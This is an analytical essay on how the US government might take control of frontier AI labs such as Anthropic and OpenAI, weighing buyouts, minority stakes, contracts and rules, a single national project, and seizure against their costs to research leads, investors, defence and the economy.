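Slower deployment could help workers whose jobs AI is replacing. Steven Davis and Till von Wachter found in 2011 that losing a stable job in a mass layoff cost American men the equivalent of 1.4 years of earnings over their lifetimes when unemployment was below 6%, and 2.8 years when it was above 8%. Spreading layoffs over a longer period could therefore reduce each worker's loss, as long as unemployment stayed low. A takeover that caused a recession would increase that loss. Slowing a single lab would protect few jobs, however, because employers could buy similar models from its rivals.

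### Compensation and public debt

Buying Anthropic for $1.5 trillion would increase federal debt by 4.7% of GDP. Debt held by the public is already about as large as GDP. At a rate of 4%, interest on the purchase would be $60 billion a year, nearly as much as Anthropic's annualised revenue. The company's operating profit for the second and third quarters combined was only about $400 million, so taxpayers would have to pay almost all of the interest for some years.

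The extra borrowing might also raise interest rates slightly. The Congressional Budget Office assumes that rates rise by about 0.02 percentage points for each percentage point added to the ratio of debt to output. On that assumption, the purchase would raise rates by a little under 0.1 percentage points, which would eventually add about $30 billion a year to the interest on the government's other debt. The effect could be smaller if lenders regarded the lab as an asset that offset the borrowing.

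The government would pay $1.5 trillion for a company worth that much, so at first it would be no poorer. If the takeover then halved the lab's value, taxpayers would lose $750 billion, or about $5,600 per American household. With full compensation, taxpayers rather than shareholders would bear the risk that the self-defeat argument is right.

Buying all the shares for cash would protect the rest of the economy from some of the shock. Shareholders who received cash for their full holdings would have no reason to spend less, and investors in other companies would have less to fear from a future takeover. A government that took only Anthropic's two control shares would borrow far less. But the other shareholders would bear most of any fall in value, and they might cut their spending and sue.

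## How the outcome depends on the form and timing of control

The self-defeat argument concerns a government that uses force against one lab while that lab's researchers are still hard to replace. Governments can take milder steps, such as accepting a small share in every lab or steering the labs through contracts and rules. More drastically, they can merge the labs into a single national project. They can also act now or wait until AI does most of the research.

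### Minority stakes

On 5 June 2026, President Trump told reporters that a government stake in AI companies could be "a partnership with the American public", as Columbia Gorge News reported. The idea came largely from OpenAI. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, first pitched it to the administration in early 2025, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026). In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. Under the plan discussed in June, the company would donate shares to start the fund.

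Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would impose a one-time 50% tax, payable in shares, on AI companies with annual sales above $200 million (Roll Call, 2026). A seven-member commission would hold the voting shares (The Online Citizen, *Sanders introduces bill for 50% tax on largest AI firms*, 2026). The government would have as many board seats as the other owners and could block decisions it considered harmful (The Deep Dive, *Sanders Bill Would Force AI Companies to Hand 50% of Their Equity*). That would be a takeover, whereas a 5% donation would normally leave the managers in charge.

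Sanders's office values the fund at $7 trillion, enough to pay every American $1,000 a year, according to Tom's Hardware. The fund would own half of the companies, so together they must be worth $14 trillion. OpenAI and Anthropic were worth about $1.8 trillion in June, so the estimate depends mostly on much larger companies. The payments would cost about $350 billion a year, and AI labs don't pay dividends. In Mueller (2026), *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes*, Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, says he does not expect normal dividends "for a very long time". The fund would have to sell shares to pay citizens, and would lose votes with each sale.

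Neither proposal had got far by the autumn. Fortune (2026) found no official cosponsors for Sanders's bill in June. Mueller reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put AI shares into Trump Accounts, the administration's investment accounts for children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund. Executives at Microsoft and Meta were unenthusiastic about the idea. In early July, the press reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government a 5% stake, which PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems* estimated to be worth $42.6 billion. A source told Freifeld and Alper that the administration had held no such talks with Anthropic.

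Trump ruled out nationalising the labs in an interview on 28 September. But when asked why the government did not take shares in them, he replied, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*).

Trump's model is the government's stake in the chip maker Intel. In August 2025, the government bought 9.9% of the company for $8.9 billion, mostly with grants it had already promised Intel. It paid $20.47 a share when the market price was nearly $25, took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. It also got the right to buy about 5% more at $20 a share if Intel gave up majority ownership of its factories. By May 2026, the stake was worth more than $50 billion, according to Quartz (2026).

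The rise made the government a large profit on paper, but it is poor evidence that state ownership improved Intel. Nvidia and SoftBank also invested in 2025, and demand for chips was strong. Intel had warned that the stake might hurt its sales abroad, which provided 76% of its revenue. The deal would also be hard to repeat with an AI lab. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, a 9.9% stake in Anthropic would cost about $149 billion. With no large grants to convert into shares, the government would need a gift, a tax or a threat to get the stake without buying it.

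The government got much more control over US Steel without buying any ordinary shares. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought the company for about $15 billion in June 2025, the US government received a "golden share", which has no claim on profits. US Steel needs the president's consent to cut promised investment, move its headquarters, shift production abroad or close certain plants, and the president can appoint a director. In September 2025, US Steel planned to stop processing steel at its mill in Granite City, Illinois. Lutnick told the company that Trump would use the golden share to prevent this, and it backed down. In December, it announced that it would restart a blast furnace there, citing demand.

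A golden share in a lab could give officials a veto over releasing a model abroad or retiring one that the armed forces use. It would be less effective at keeping research going, because a lab can keep a research team open on paper after its best people have left, which is harder for officials to see than an idle steel mill.

Even a passive stake would give the government a conflict of interest. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) points out that the government would have a financial interest in decisions about whether to limit an OpenAI release. If it owned 5% of OpenAI and none of Anthropic, it would also gain whenever an order against Anthropic sent customers to OpenAI. Equal stakes in every lab would remove the incentive to favour one over another, but the government would still have a financial interest in whether it limited their releases.

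### Control through contracts and rules

In 2024, Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis argued that the government could get the control it wanted without owning the labs. They expected it to use a growing set of measures, which they called "soft nationalisation", such as security rules, limits on customers, oversight of training and government projects inside the labs. They saw full nationalisation as a last resort because the leading companies were too valuable, too closely tied to the rest of the economy and too well defended in court and in Congress. They also thought the government cared mainly about national security and so had little use for control over ordinary commercial products.

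Events in 2026 mostly fit this prediction. Officials forced two Anthropic models off the market in June, won concessions from the company and persuaded OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, all without the government owning a share in either company.

The prediction fits events less well in two respects. Cheng and Katzke expected the government to avoid measures that slowed American research, but the June order kept Anthropic's own foreign employees from using its best models for two weeks. The Pentagon also failed to make Anthropic drop its two restrictions and had to get the terms it wanted from other companies. jhallard's explanation for both is that rules are good at slowing a company that resists but can't easily make any company more capable.

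One reader of Cheng and Katzke's argument objected that if officials became seriously worried about superintelligence, they would nationalise the labs, or do something very similar, despite the legal and economic obstacles. Cheng and Katzke's side replied that politicians would probably take several years to become that worried, and would try milder measures first. The events of 2026 cannot settle the disagreement, because the government has not yet faced an emergency that milder measures failed to contain.

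Informal control is also hard for outsiders to check. In August, the White House went through a framework for evaluating models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others but would not publish it (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). A lab that gave something up in a private meeting would have little evidence to show a court, and its shareholders would probably receive no compensation.

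### One national project

The most ambitious proposals would pool the labs' researchers and chips in one state-directed project. In a 2024 report, a commission that advises Congress on China called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AI as capable as people in every area. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, suggests that the government might not have to buy the labs, because it could use the Defense Production Act to claim so much of the country's compute that private companies could no longer train leading models. It is uncertain whether the courts would allow this.

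Security is the main claimed benefit. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that in 2024 no AI company met the third of five security levels defined by RAND, a research organisation. That level is likely to stop criminal gangs and disloyal insiders. RAND also found that, without government help, a lab might be unable to keep its model weights from a determined foreign state. A single project would have fewer sites to guard, but a successful thief would get everything at once.

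Pooling could also give researchers more time for safety. In November 2026, Anthropic led its American rivals by about ten weeks. If it had stopped for three months to study a worrying model, it would have lost that lead. A pooled project five months ahead of China could stop for three months and still be two months ahead. This is the best argument for a single project, but it would have to keep up its speed. If it were 20% slower than Chinese labs, it would lose its five-month lead in just over two years with no gain in safety.

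The project would also need people with the power to stop it. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress to approve or reject new training runs, and a protected channel for staff to report dangers. One precedent for the channel is the American government's system for urgent intelligence messages, which in its first year cut the time warnings took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. This is good evidence that warnings can reach officials quickly, but not that officials would halt a project they were racing to finish.

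Belfield prefers a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. It would begin with a pilot and absorb the remaining projects later, so the partners could stop if the pilot fell behind. Belfield expects this partnership to seem less threatening and more legitimate than a purely American project, but building such institutions might take years or decades.

The main drawback of a single project is the loss of independent attempts. jhallard cites OpenAI's early bet on reasoning models as a gamble that still benefits the company. Suppose four labs each have an independent one-in-four chance of finding an important new method in a year. The chance that at least one succeeds is 68%, compared with 25% for a single project that makes one bet. The project could run several teams in parallel, as the Manhattan Project did when it tried three ways of enriching uranium while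 also producing plutonium. But the same leaders would divide the chips among the teams, and no American competitor could prove them wrong.

### Seizing a single lab

Forced seizure of one lab is the form of control most likely to be self-defeating, because other American labs could still hire its staff and serve its customers. It makes most sense in a short emergency. If only one company had a model that could find dangerous flaws in the software of power stations, and it refused to help, the government could seize the model and use it for a few months before rivals matched it. That use might justify the later loss of the lab's lead.

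Even in that case, the government might do better to negotiate. In April 2026, while the Pentagon was treating Anthropic as a security risk, the White House was discussing terms for other agencies to use Mythos, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). The National Security Agency reportedly got the model that month.

A seizure could also make other labs more secretive. Labs submit new models for official review voluntarily, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm*. If the government seized a company soon after it had shown officials a powerful model, other companies would have a strong reason to show them less. Congress could make the reviews compulsory, but officials would still depend on the labs' staff to tell them about unfinished work.

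### The four forms compared

The table assumes that a minority stake gives the government no control and that a seizure happens before AI can replace the lab's researchers. A dagger (†) marks a judgement supported only by argument.

| Form | Lab's lead | Investors | Defence | Economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority stake | Little change, because terms like Intel's leave managers in charge. | A small loss, because a donated 5% costs the other owners a twentieth of their holding. | Little change, because passive shares don't alter what the armed forces may do with a model.† | Little change, because the donation mostly moves wealth from shareholders to the public.† |
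| Contracts and rules | A brief setback at most so far, because Anthropic led again five months after the June order. | A small effect so far, because Anthropic's value rose despite both disputes. | Mixed, because the Pentagon got its terms from other suppliers but gave up much of its use of Claude. | A small effect so far, because customers could use other models in June. |
| One national project | Uncertain, because pooled chips would help but the loss of rivals would hurt.† | A very large loss unless the state pays in full, because it affects every lab.† | Better security but no second supplier.† | The largest risk, because businesses could not switch to another American lab.† |
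| Seizure of one lab | Probably lost, because American rivals are only weeks behind. | A loss that depends on the price paid, and that could spread to other labs.† | More permitted uses of a model that falls behind.† | A modest loss, because most customers could move to rivals. |

The evidence is strongest for contracts and rules because the government has used them. The row for a single project is based only on argument, since no country has merged several competing frontier labs.

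### jhallard's four end states

jhallard describes four situations in which the struggle between the government and the labs might settle.

In one scenario, the government picks a champion, probably a cooperative lab that is behind, and gives it chips, contracts and other help. Competitors give up, and the champion slows down because it has no competition. The weakest assumption is that competitors would give up. Government contracts provide less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue, so a lab could lose them all and still have a reason to compete. The government would also have to restrict the chips, power or sales of the champion's rivals. An early sign would be several such decisions in a row that favoured the same lab, especially if it did poorly in independent tests. *The Two-Faced Trump Anthropic Policy The White House Won't Explain*, citing Axios, describes official interventions that constrained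 some AI companies and favoured others. But the administration restricted OpenAI's next model soon afterwards, and Trump had dinner with Amodei in September, so the administration had not settled on a champion.

In another scenario, several labs compete to be the government's favourite partner. The best models stay in the United States, but labs put more effort into what officials can measure, and safety rules shift towards what the current administration wants. This assumes that pleasing the government changes a lab's main product. A lab could instead make a separate version for officials, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov, and let commercial customers judge its other models. The clearest early sign of this scenario would be models that did well in official tests but badly with paying customers. Outsiders cannot check for this while the evaluation framework is secret.

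Labs were already competing for official approval in 2026. OpenAI's offer of shares became public days after Washington had delayed GPT-5.6, and PYMNTS describes the offer as an attempt to reduce tension with the White House. Anthropic had also sought approval, even before its dispute with the Pentagon. 404 Media quotes a statement in which Amodei pointed out that the company had publicly praised Trump's AI plan.

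In the third end state, researchers and investors leave, and the most advanced AI development moves abroad or to open-weight developers. The government gets adequate models on its own terms, but the country loses its lead. The weakest assumption is that the people who left would find enough compute outside the United States and China. A sign of this outcome would be a group of senior researchers moving to a foreign lab that had just secured enough chips to train a leading model. Resignations alone would not be a sign, because most researchers who resign join another American lab.

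In the last case, the government waits until automation has made the labs easier to control. jhallard thinks this may be the most likely outcome in the long run, but doubts that politicians will be patient enough. Early signs would include a lab that maintained its pace with fewer research staff, and officials obtaining new legal powers but not using them.

Waiting until the lab's research is automated would make staff departures less damaging, but rivals could still catch up because their research would be automated too. If automation doubled every lab's pace, rivals would close a three-month lead in six weeks. Even a short interruption caused by the takeover could then lose the lead sooner than it would today.

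Waiting could also be dangerous for the public. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that someone could steal or misuse a powerful model, or lose control of it, while the lab is still using it only internally. Automated research would increase that danger by producing more powerful models faster. A government can safely wait until the research is automated if it mainly wants better terms for its armed forces, but not if it wants a takeover to keep control of such models.

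### Terms that would limit the damage

A government that decided to take control could reduce the harm by first promising in law to pay investors the undisturbed price (the price before its threats affected the market), offer staff terms that persuade them to stay, use several suppliers, and end its control by a set date.

Fair payment has good precedents. When France bought the last 16% of the electricity company EDF, it paid €12 a share, 53% more than the price the day before it announced its plan in July 2022. Some shareholders still sued for more. Paying investors what their shares were worth before news of a takeover would protect them and reduce the shock to the economy, but it would do little to keep a lab ahead. It might even make it easier for researchers to leave, because they would have cash instead of shares that they hoped would rise.

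Retention terms matter most for the lab's lead. The economist J. Daniel Kim found that when larger companies bought American high-tech start-ups, 33% of the acquired workers left within a year, compared with 12% of similar people the buyers hired normally. People seem more likely to leave an employer they did not choose. If a third of a seized lab's researchers left and nobody replaced them, the lab would slow by about 27% at August's level of automation, and a three-month lead would last 11 months.

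The government could easily afford retention payments, but they would not be enough to keep researchers who are already rich. It would probably also have to offer a civilian employer and freedom to discuss the work, both of which Groves conceded at Los Alamos. A right to refuse weapons projects might help too, although nobody has tested that at a seized lab.

There is a strong case for keeping several suppliers, because one may fail. In 2014, NASA hired both Boeing and SpaceX to carry astronauts to the International Space Station, and gave Boeing the larger contract. SpaceX began flying crews in 2020. Boeing's capsule first carried astronauts in 2024, and NASA sent it home empty because of technical problems. The two astronauts returned on a SpaceX capsule in March 2025. If NASA had hired only Boeing, it would have had no American alternative. To have similar protection in AI, a government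 that took over one lab would have to let rival labs keep their chips and staff, and continue to buy from them.

An end date would reassure investors if they believed it. The best precedent is the American railways, which President Wilson took over in December 1917. Congress promised the owners yearly payments based on their income in the three years to June 1917, and required the government to return the lines within 21 months of a peace treaty. The owners got them back in March 1920. Taxpayers lost about $1 billion, so the terms moved the cost from shareholders to the public.

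Without a legal deadline, temporary ownership can last a long time. Britain rescued the Royal Bank of Scotland in 2008 and sold its last shares only in 2025. Trump has said the government could sell its Intel shares slowly, according to Malay Mail (2026), but that does not commit the government to selling them.

A deadline for ending government control would also work better for some forms of control than for others. The government could return a single lab to its owners, although the lab might have lost customers and fallen behind by then. A national project that combined the labs would be hard to undo, because researchers from every lab would have learned each other's methods.
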